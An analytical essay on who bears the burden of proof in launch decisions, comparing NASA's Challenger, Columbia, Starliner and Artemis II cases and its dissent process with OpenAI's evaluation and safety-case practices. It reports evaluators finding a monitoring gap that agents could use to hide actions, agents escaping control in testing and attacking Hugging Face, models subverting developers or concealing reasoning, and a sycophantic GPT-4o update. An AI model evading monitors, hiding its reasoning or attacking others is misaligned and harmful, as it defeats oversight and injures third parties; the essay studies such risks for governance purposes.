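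Goodfire's independence is also open to question. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Three safety researchers called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, reportedly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. They may have a grievance, but they also know how such collaborations work. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that during his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access.

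The new terms handle cuts to evaluators' findings better than those of an earlier trial. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Under the new terms, Apollo may explain how any such cuts affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable.

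The trial also shows that evaluators who can't check a fix or delay a launch until the fix works depend on the company to act. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards in actual use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

None of the four assessments directly examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though thezvi considers checking this an evaluator's main job. The closest is a second assessment that OpenAI and Transluce hope to carry out in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions, so it could show what OpenAI does when a model fails a test.

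### Audits, the White House accord and the courts

OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". The narrow terms may well satisfy that commitment but fall short of Altman's. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can use it to compel a company to cancel a launch.

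An audit required by law, as in Illinois, is harder for a company to avoid. Auditors with access to the files could have discovered that Microsoft had no clearance for its Indian test. But an audit can stop a launch only if the law forbids release until the auditor is satisfied, or lets a regulator act on the findings. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* mentions a bill in Congress that would require developers to submit their most powerful models for independent security audits. Those audits could stop a launch only under the same conditions.

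Companies also behave differently when they expect an audit, because a manager who knows an outsider will read the records has a reason to wait for a missing review. This helps most with bypassed reviews, which leave an obvious gap in the records, and less with decisions like the one on the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI heard the objection and broke no rules.

The EU's AI Act goes further, allowing the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine it for refusing. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before launch, so this power mainly serves to end a release that has already begun. Until then, the Commission depends heavily on the company's own reports. OpenAI has committed to updating its report on a model when it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, and to considering an update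 every six months for its most capable models.

Courts can also issue binding orders, as the New Mexico court did when it restricted Meta's chatbots, but they are slow. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it develops and tests models. He alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out his company over a problem every major AI developer had identified (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

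The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 such incidents as one violation each, the penalties would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Bonta is also seeking injunctions, which would matter far more. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which might give a future objector a rule to cite before a test begins. No court has yet ruled on his claims.

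## When objectors must prove harm

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because of the cold. A little over two hours into a teleconference, their managers withdrew the advice, although the company still called its data inconclusive. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

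The central question in the dispute was who had the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence. An inconclusive result delays the launch if the developer has to show that the product is safe, but lets it go ahead if an objector has to show that the product is dangerous.

### The Challenger teleconference

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took testimony from the main participants. The engineers were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. On the coldest earlier launch, with the O-rings at 53 °F (12 °C), hot gas had got past the first seal and left jet-black grease behind it. The forecast for Challenger was 26 °F (−3 °C), so the engineers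 recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 °F.

Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75 °F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, and that he had inspected the parts himself. But when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back.

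Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had a serious counter-argument. The shuttle had flown 24 times under launch rules that set no temperature limit for the joints, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. An O-ring had also sealed at 30 °F in two tests. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

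Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, and its managers gave it up. They left the call for half an hour to confer. Boisjoly and Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said it was time for a management decision and asked Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, who had presented the recommendation not to launch, then joined Mason and two other managers in supporting the launch.

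Lund testified that NASA normally made Thiokol prove that its rockets were ready to fly, but that this time the roles had switched. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Boisjoly quoted a colleague's view that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Both men spoke after the accident, and Lund said he had recognised the change only several days later. Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him. Still, Lund had supported the launch and Boisjoly had opposed it, so their agreement is fairly good evidence of what NASA had asked of them.

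The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible. Even on the day of the accident, five of the seals held, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong. The engineers knew only that the cold raised the risk by an unknown amount.

The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

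### Columbia

NASA's managers reversed the burden of proof again 17 years later, this time during a flight. Foam struck the shuttle Columbia 81.9 seconds after launch in January 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers concluded that the strike did not threaten the mission, despite their engineers' concerns, and turned down the engineers' request for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. The board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove that it was safe. Columbia broke apart on re-entry, killing its seven astronauts.

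In this case, the people who had to prove harm didn't control the evidence. Managers could refuse the pictures and then cite the lack of proof. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's view that managers might have changed their assessment of the risk before both accidents if fewer signals had been missing. An AI tester is in a similar position if a manager decides how long testing lasts and what it measures.

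### What a clean test leaves open

Evidence about a rare harm is often inconclusive because the test is too small. Suppose that a harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, and that the conversations are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no case in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, a clean test rules out any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains possible:

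*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A developer that finds no cases in 10,000 conversations can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. Across 500 million conversations, that upper limit would allow 150,000 cases, though the true number may be far lower, even zero. If an objector fears 100,000 cases, the test can neither confirm nor refute the fear, so the launch decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. To bring the limit down to one in a million, which would still allow 500 cases, the developer would have to test three million conversations and find no cases.

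Mulloy's 24 flights were weak evidence for the same reason. They ruled out only loss rates above roughly 12 per cent. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* counts two fatal accidents in 113 flights, or about 1.8 per cent. At that rate, a run of 24 flights would have no losses nearly two-thirds of the time.

The formula also gives too low a limit when the test conversations are too alike. If testers run each of 200 prompts 50 times, they have 10,000 conversations but only 200 situations. When the harm depends mainly on the situation, the limit is closer to 3 in 200, or 1.5 per cent.

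The test also has to resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees used a model designed for long tasks, it failed in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation is most useful when its tasks match real ones in kind and length.

### Harms the test does not measure

This calculation assumes that testers would notice every case of harm. If they notice only a share *d* of cases, the limit becomes 3/(*dn*). With 10,000 clean conversations and a 10 per cent chance of noticing each case, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 1.5 million cases among 500 million conversations. If testers can't notice the harm, a clean result is compatible with any rate.

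The O-ring tests at 30 °F had a similar weakness. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, questioned Mulloy, he acknowledged that they had used a test device rather than an actual joint.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so good scores on its other tests could not answer the testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o. The testers' remarks were weak evidence of harm, but there was hardly any evidence against it. The company put the burden of proof on the testers when it asked whether to withhold the update based on their "subjective flags" alone. If the burden had been on the people who wanted to launch, they would have needed a result showing that nothing was wrong with the model's manner, and they had none. OpenAI later wrote that the testers had picked up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

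OpenAI takes on more of the burden of proof for severe risks, because a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be measurable, among other criteria, before the company tracks it. This requirement is practical, because nobody can set a threshold for something they can't measure, but it also leaves objectors with the burden for the harms that are hardest to prove.

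### When the developer must show safety

Requiring a safety case is one way to put the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

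*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers work. They draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for and specify the conditions in which people will use it. They assess what could go wrong and how badly, add safeguards, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This work lasts from the start of development until the system is retired.

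A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones that evidence could contradict. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, for example, covers four such claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
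- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about detection matters most, because seeing no attempts is weak evidence unless someone would have noticed them. If a model learned to conceal its reasoning, a reviewer would also have to doubt the clean results from evaluations and internal use.

On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a similar requirement for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models gain new abilities as they improve, which makes them harder to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

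Under the proposal, several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case, including in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, notes that the guidelines also provide for dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why. A person who disagreed would therefore have a way to object, but the proposal covers only training, not launches.

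Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later suggested an industry-wide standard that would require developers to prove their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom reports that OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures. Because the burden of proof would begin only at the threshold, a developer that measured its own models could influence when it had to prove anything.

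### Criticisms of safety cases

A developer that writes and approves its own safety case is judging its own work. Its staff must write much of the case because they know the system best, but they also choose which claims to include and which tests to run. All the approvers in OpenAI's proposal are its own managers, and a research leader has an interest in finishing a training run. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that veto power does not rest with one level of management.

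Outside auditors could deal with the conflict of interest, but they would still need to tell a good safety case from a bad one. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects this to result in "safetywashing", in which companies continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. Westover prefers limits that require no such judgement, such as a six-month wait before companies can use a new model for AI research, but acknowledges that auditors might instead hold models back for too long.

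A safety case is also only as complete as its list of dangers. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that frontier AI will produce "not just the unexpected, but the unexpectable". Long doubts that established safety methods transfer easily to advanced AI. For example, engineers usually argue that a system is safe for its intended use under specified conditions, but people use a general chatbot for almost anything.

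No developer can prove that a model carries no risk, because 3/*n* stays above zero no matter how many clean conversations the developer collects. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, so someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. A developer that sets this limit after seeing its test results can make almost any model pass.

### What objectors should still have to show

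There is a good argument for leaving some of the burden of proof with objectors, because an employee can quickly imagine more harms than the company can disprove. Suppose that 20 reviewers examine a harmless model, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of raising a mistaken objection. If any objection stopped a launch until the company disproved it, 88 per cent of harmless launches would stop (1 − 0.9²⁰). Managers would soon look for ways round the rule, or discourage people from objecting.

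Courts sometimes divide the burden of proof. One side has to produce enough evidence to make a question worth deciding, and the other has to persuade the court of the answer. A launch process could similarly require the objector to say what harm they expect, in what circumstances and why. The developer would then have to show that the risk was acceptable.

Boisjoly did what this rule would require of an objector. He explained how cold could stop the seal from working, inspected the soot from an earlier flight, and named the temperature below which he had no evidence. NASA also wanted him to settle the question. The GPT-4o testers who said only that the model felt slightly off would have more trouble meeting the requirement. The Model Behavior team would have met it easily if, as the New York Times reported, it had called the model too sycophantic.

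The objector shouldn't need a measurement to get this far, because taking one may require permission from the managers they disagree with, as the Columbia engineers found.

### A low threshold for a short delay

How much an objector has to show can also depend on what they are asking for. A specific worry might justify a delay of a few days, while cancellation, which usually costs far more, would require much stronger evidence. A company could write such a rule as follows:

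| Request | What the objector has to show | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of a few days | A specific harm and a reason to expect it | Run a test that could detect it |
| Longer delay or limited release | A bad test result, or similar reports from several testers | Show that the rate is below a limit set in advance |
| Cancellation | Good evidence of serious harm that safeguards don't prevent | Rebut the evidence or cancel |

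The distinction might have saved Challenger. NASA had already postponed the launch by a day because of crosswinds. Thiokol's programme manager at first advised only against launching the next morning, but the engineers had stated their advice as a minimum temperature. Mulloy treated that minimum as a new rule for every flight, which might ground the shuttle until April, and he challenged the data on that basis. The engineers could probably have met a lower standard of proof for delaying the launch until the weather was warmer.

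Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious security alerts, an alert that staff can't rule out is enough to pause research, but restarting can require more. Help Net Security reported that the company wanted "more evidence of alignment" before beginning the large training run it had on hold in August 2026. Similarly, OpenAI paused employees' access to the model for long tasks, then built new tests from the failures it had seen before restoring limited access.

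If ten objections each delayed a launch by three days, one after another, the launch would be a month late, so reviewers need a common deadline for raising objections. A delay also achieves little unless somebody uses it to run a test that could detect the harm.

Even a suitable test may be inconclusive when time runs out. The company has to decide beforehand what happens then, or a manager who wants to launch can go back to asking the objector for proof. If the possible harm is mild and easy to reverse, the company might reasonably launch to a small group and watch closely. If the possible harm is severe and irreversible, the company should keep the burden of proof and delay the launch.

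## NASA's technical authority and dissent process as a model

The Columbia engineers could not get the pictures that might have proved them right, because the managers who disagreed with them controlled the request. After the accident, investigators wanted to give some of that power to engineers outside the shuttle programme. NASA now has two safeguards that an AI developer could copy, though neither has worked reliably. Certain independent officials must agree before a programme accepts a safety risk, and anyone who disagrees with a decision can take the dispute to higher management.

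### What the Columbia board recommended

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA had a reliability office in the early 1960s, but the human spaceflight programme paid for it, and by 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts. After three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which still reviews NASA's safety from outside but can only advise.

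In 2003 the Columbia board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority for the shuttle. According to the board's list of powers, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set the technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would also analyse hazards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

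The power over waivers matters because a limit doesn't protect anyone if people who are behind schedule can exempt themselves from it. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said in a report by Warwick. The power over anomalies also matters, because an odd event may never be properly investigated if nobody classifies it as an anomaly.

### How NASA built it

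NASA reorganised its management in 2005. It later traced both its technical authority and its protection of dissent to the board's findings (NASA, 2013). NASA set up three agency-wide lines of authority (engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical) rather than one body for the shuttle.

According to NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2023), technical authority starts with the Administrator, who heads the agency. The Administrator delegates authority over engineering and safety through the Associate Administrator, the top civil servant, to the Chief Engineer and the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance. These two chiefs delegate it to the directors of NASA's centres, and selected individuals below the directors do much of the checking. The Chief Health and Medical Officer leads the medical line of authority. NASA appoints and funds all these officials separately from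 the programmes they check.

Before NASA accepts a risk to safety or to a mission's success, the handbook requires agreement from several people:

- The relevant technical authorities must formally agree, on technical grounds, that the risk is acceptable.
- If the risk is to human safety, the people who will bear it must agree to do so, either themselves or through an official spokesperson, along with their supervisors.
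- The manager responsible for the programme, project or operation must formally accept the risk.

If a technical authority refuses to agree, the manager can take the dispute higher and the Administrator can side with the manager, so the technical authorities don't quite have a veto. NASA launched a shuttle in 2006 over two objections. But a manager can't simply note the refusal and carry on. Under *Waiver FAQs*, NASA guidance from the late 2000s, a technical authority's direction on its own requirements bound the programme unless the programme appealed. Whoever wanted to go ahead therefore had to start the appeal, whereas in the AI cases that fell to the objector.

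NASA also has rules for exempting programmes from its requirements. Normally, only the level of the organisation that set a requirement can exempt a programme from it. The next level up learns of the request and can overrule the decision, and NASA records any exemption it approves.

The independence of these officials has repeatedly needed strengthening. In 2018, the Mission Support Council approved a plan to define the minimum core of independently funded technical authority and find the gaps in it, according to its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo*. This was 15 years after the board had asked for independent funding. NASA listed technical authority among its biggest challenges when the safety panel published its 2025 report. The panel warned that NASA was losing staff and relying on service contracts that blurred accountability for safety, according to SpaceQ's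 *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reported that Amit Kshatriya, the Associate Administrator, also became Chief Engineer in May 2026. An engineer who appealed past the Chief Engineer would previously have reached the Associate Administrator, who might have taken a fresh view, but would now reach the same person. One benefit of the change is that the directorates that run NASA's missions now report to the Administrator, so the Chief Engineer doesn't manage them.

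### How a formal dissent works

NASA called this procedure "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020 and now calls it Formal Dissent, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023). NPR 7120.5 contains NASA's main rules for managing spaceflight projects. An interim version that NASA (2024) issued to run until December 2025 kept the older process and added a faster route upwards. The governance handbook gives the steps:

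1. A team member who has heard a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or dissent. A dissent must concern something that the person thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review.
2. The dissenter asks for the disagreement to go on record and through the formal process.
3. Both sides together write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
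4. They present this jointly to the next level of management. A centre director can ask for a quick hearing at any level, up to the Administrator.
5. An official who rejects the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.
6. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator.

The option to disagree but support the decision keeps small disputes from overloading the dissent process. It also makes people less likely to mistake silence for agreement, because a colleague can support a plan after telling everyone they think it is wrong.

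The joint statement is the most useful part of NASA's process for an AI company. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files in 6 of 500 tests. The tester and the product manager can agree on that number, and that all six deletions happened when the agent had administrator access. They may then disagree only about how many customers will grant such access. The executive who decides sees a narrow question that someone could investigate. Nobody between the tester and the executive can soften the warning without the tester noticing, as may have happened with the evaluation of Google's Bard.

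NASA rejects dissents that rest on "vague or unyielding opposition", so a dissent from the GPT-4o testers who felt that something was slightly off in April 2025 would probably have failed at the third step of NASA's process. The separate requirement for technical agreement would have helped them more, because an independent reviewer would have had to agree that the risk from the model's new manner was acceptable. OpenAI had no sycophancy test to support that judgment.

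### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024, on a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. Five thrusters failed during the approach, and the capsule couldn't move forward until four of them recovered. On 24 August, after weeks of testing, NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

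NASA's Starliner decision at first looked like a success for the culture the agency had tried to build after Columbia. Engineers didn't know how much use the thrusters could take before they lost power. NASA treated that uncertainty as a reason to keep people off the capsule, the opposite of what it had done with Challenger. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) quotes Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, on "combating organizational silence", even if that meant moving slowly. Officials said the final decision was unanimous. The safety panel commended NASA's handling of the mission (Tribou, 2025, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*).

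A year later NASA published a much harsher investigation, based partly on 66 interviews, which The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes. Interviewees said that forceful people at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme had presented the data too optimistically, and that disagreeing felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some thought NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Interviewees also remembered yelling, although the programme's manager, Steve Stich, had said in 2024 that it wasn't "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". Roberto (2026), who had helped write a study of an earlier failed mission, recognised many of the same problems.

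Formal Dissent was little help against this kind of pressure. When reporters asked in August 2024 about rumoured dissents, officials replied that there was no consensus yet and so nothing to dissent from. This matched the handbook, which defines a dissent as disagreement with a decision or action. But the lobbying that interviewees described took place before the decision, while teams were still analysing the data and debating what it meant. Anyone who had given up arguing by the time of the decision on 24 August had missed the stage that mattered, though fortunately the decision went their way.

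Nobody used the power to declare an anomaly either. The safety panel found that NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a declaration would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation. Without one, it was unclear for a long time who was responsible for the risk and who could make decisions. Many staff thought their only task was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner. The case illustrates why the Columbia board wanted an independent authority to make such classifications.

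The decision to launch with a crew was a worse failure. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first one had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits Boeing had qualified them for. The investigators wrote that NASA accepted the risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". If NASA followed its own handbook, its technical authorities had agreed that this risk was acceptable.

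Part of the explanation is that NASA had bought Starliner as a service and took a "hands-off approach" early on, so NASA lacked data about the capsule. An independent reviewer can still approve something dangerous when the supplier has the evidence. Separate funding also had not kept the programme's goals out of engineering judgements. NASA admitted that it had let its wish for two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions, and Aerospace America reported that this wish had at times overridden technical concerns.

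The schedule probably made it harder to stop and think. The launch date kept slipping, so the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch. AI companies are in a similar position because they usually have another model close to release.

During the empty capsule's return, another thruster failed and left a single spare. If that had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. After the landing, officials said the crew would have been safe, which was true of the flight as it happened but gave little idea of the risk. In June 2026 NASA still had no date for Starliner's next flight, which will carry no crew, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

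### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2022 the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned from the Moon with chunks missing from its heat shield. According to Moon Monday, NASA concluded that the material had cracked because it wasn't porous enough to release hot gas. For Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, NASA kept the same type of shield and changed the re-entry path to reduce heat build-up. A different shield would have meant "even further schedule slippage", according to a source quoted by Scientific American.

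The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist and former astronaut who had flown on the first shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia. He had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to listen, according to AccuWeather. In an open letter in January 2026, he argued that NASA had not fully characterised the risks (New Space Economy).

Jared Isaacman, the new Administrator, invited Camarda and another sceptical former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to headquarters on 8 January. They met the engineers who had investigated the heat shield and the chair of an independent review team. Isaacman also invited two reporters, including Eric Berger, who described the meeting in *Is Orion’s heat shield really safe?*. According to Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned despite heat shield questions*, Isaacman said at the outset that he accepted the decision to fly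 and hoped that access to the experts would ease the critics' concerns. Camarda complains in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman declared the decision final and that he wasn't allowed to present his case.

In both versions, Isaacman had made his decision before the meeting, so it couldn't work as an appeal. He could reply that NASA's engineers had studied the shield for years, and that no agency can reopen a decision for every outside critic. NASA did let the critics question its engineers in front of reporters, which few organisations would have done. Camarda couldn't use Formal Dissent, because it is a procedure for team members and he had left NASA. It is not publicly known whether anyone still working there filed a dissent about the shield.

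The astronauts, who had to accept the risk, supported the decision. Victor Glover said the crew were "very aware" of the investigation, though he added, "we could have talked about it a little bit more" (FOX 35's *Bad behaviors*).

The crew flew around the Moon and returned safely in April 2026. That is welcome but weak evidence that NASA was right. By the formula used earlier for clean tests, a single safe flight rules out only a failure rate above 95 per cent. Someone who put the danger at one in ten would have expected a safe return nine times out of ten. The condition of the shield is a better test, because engineers can inspect it and compare it with a prediction made before re-entry. Howard Hu, who manages the capsule programme, had predicted that some charred material might come off, but less than on Artemis I, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*.

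### What an AI developer could copy

The table compares NASA's rules with OpenAI's, mainly those in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, and suggests how a developer might adapt NASA's version.

| | NASA | OpenAI | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and appointment | Separate from the programmes | Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group | The board appoints the chief reviewer and sets the budget |
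| Reporting line | Through technical officials to the Administrator | Head of safety answers to the vice president of research and safety | Chief reviewer answers to the board's safety committee |
| Risk acceptance | Technical authorities, the people at risk and the responsible manager all agree | The chief executive or a delegate accepts the risk | Reviewer and a named executive both sign |
| Exemptions | Approved by the level that set the rule, and recorded | No equivalent step in the disputed GPT-4 cases | Signed by the review body before launch |
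| Record | Joint statement of facts and positions | The group's decision and reasoning, but not necessarily its members' dissents | Joint statement, sent unchanged to the decision-maker |
| Appeal | Level by level to the Administrator | Reports of suspected breaches only | To the safety committee, before launch |

The rule in the exemptions row would have helped most with the disputes over GPT-4. Under a rule like NASA's, only the Deployment Safety Board could have exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the board's review, so the legal clearance that Sam Altman cited, according to Mira Murati, would not have been enough. Murati could have asked to see the board's written exemption. Microsoft's test in India would also have needed a written exemption.

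Separate funding for reviewers would achieve less at an AI company than at NASA. A NASA engineer's salary doesn't rise when a rocket launches, but employees of AI developers often own shares, and a reviewer who blocks an important model may lower the value of their own shares. A company could pay its reviewers entirely in cash, but it would have to offer enough to compete with the shares their colleagues receive.

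The managers who could veto a training run under OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would be less independent than NASA's technical authorities but would have more power, because a higher official can overrule NASA's technical authorities.

Reviewers with such power could stall a launch indefinitely, which OpenAI seems to have had in mind when it wrote that its Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster". NASA addresses this by passing the disagreement up to somebody more senior, who makes the decision. An AI company could do the same, with a deadline at each level. Product managers might also leave safety to the reviewer. NASA's handbook guards against this by keeping the programme manager ultimately responsible for safety, whatever the technical authority has agreed to.

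### Where the comparison breaks down

NASA spends years preparing for a crewed flight, while a chatbot may change every few weeks. An appeal that took three working days at each of five levels of management would add three weeks. That would hardly matter to a Moon mission, but a disputed chatbot version could be replaced before the appeal ended. A developer could require independent agreement only for major changes. But OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be subtle, so someone other than the product team would have to decide which changes are major.

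NASA's reviewers can also compare a design with established standards. Starliner's thrusters, for example, had a temperature limit, and engineers could show that the thrusters might exceed it, although NASA then accepted the risk. No comparable limit exists for how much a chatbot may flatter its users, so a reviewer's refusal to approve a launch can look like a matter of taste, and an approval may make the launch seem safer than anyone knows it to be. Even NASA acknowledges the need to define "how safe is safe enough" in its handbook, where it also encourages staff to make decisions faster.

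AI companies face a kind of competitive pressure that NASA did not. NASA wanted a second supplier of crewed flights, and this distorted its judgement, but it would not have gone out of business without Starliner. An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival with weaker safeguards. An internal authority can delay only its own company's models, and executives will bring this up whenever a reviewer refuses to sign.

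NASA's consent rule is the hardest to copy. Astronauts know the vehicle, can question its engineers and can decline to fly, though declining may harm their careers. A teenager talking to a companion chatbot has given no comparable consent, nor had Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents attacked it. NASA lets an official spokesperson agree on behalf of the people at risk. For the public, that spokesperson would presumably be a regulator, but even in the EU a developer can launch a model without the Commission's approval.

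## When overruling an objection is right

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both voted "no-go" on the next space shuttle flight, STS-121. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them and explained why. The shuttle Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July. The case is a good place to start asking when an override is right, because both sides put their arguments on record before anyone knew the outcome.

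### Two votes against a shuttle flight

The dispute was about 37 small foam ramps that kept ice off metal brackets on the outside of the fuel tank. Foam from another part of the tank had fatally damaged Columbia three years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that the largest piece NASA had documented coming off one of these ramps weighed 0.121 pounds (55 grams), while the piece that hit Columbia weighed 1.67 pounds (760 grams).

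Many engineers still rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", meaning they thought that foam from the ramps would probably cause a catastrophe at some point in the shuttle's remaining 17 flights (Harwood, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*, 2006). One group of propulsion engineers wrote that this "could easily happen in the life of the program" (NASASpaceflight, *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread*, 2006). NASA had never before flown a shuttle with a system it formally classified as an "unacceptable risk" (Harwood, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, 2006).

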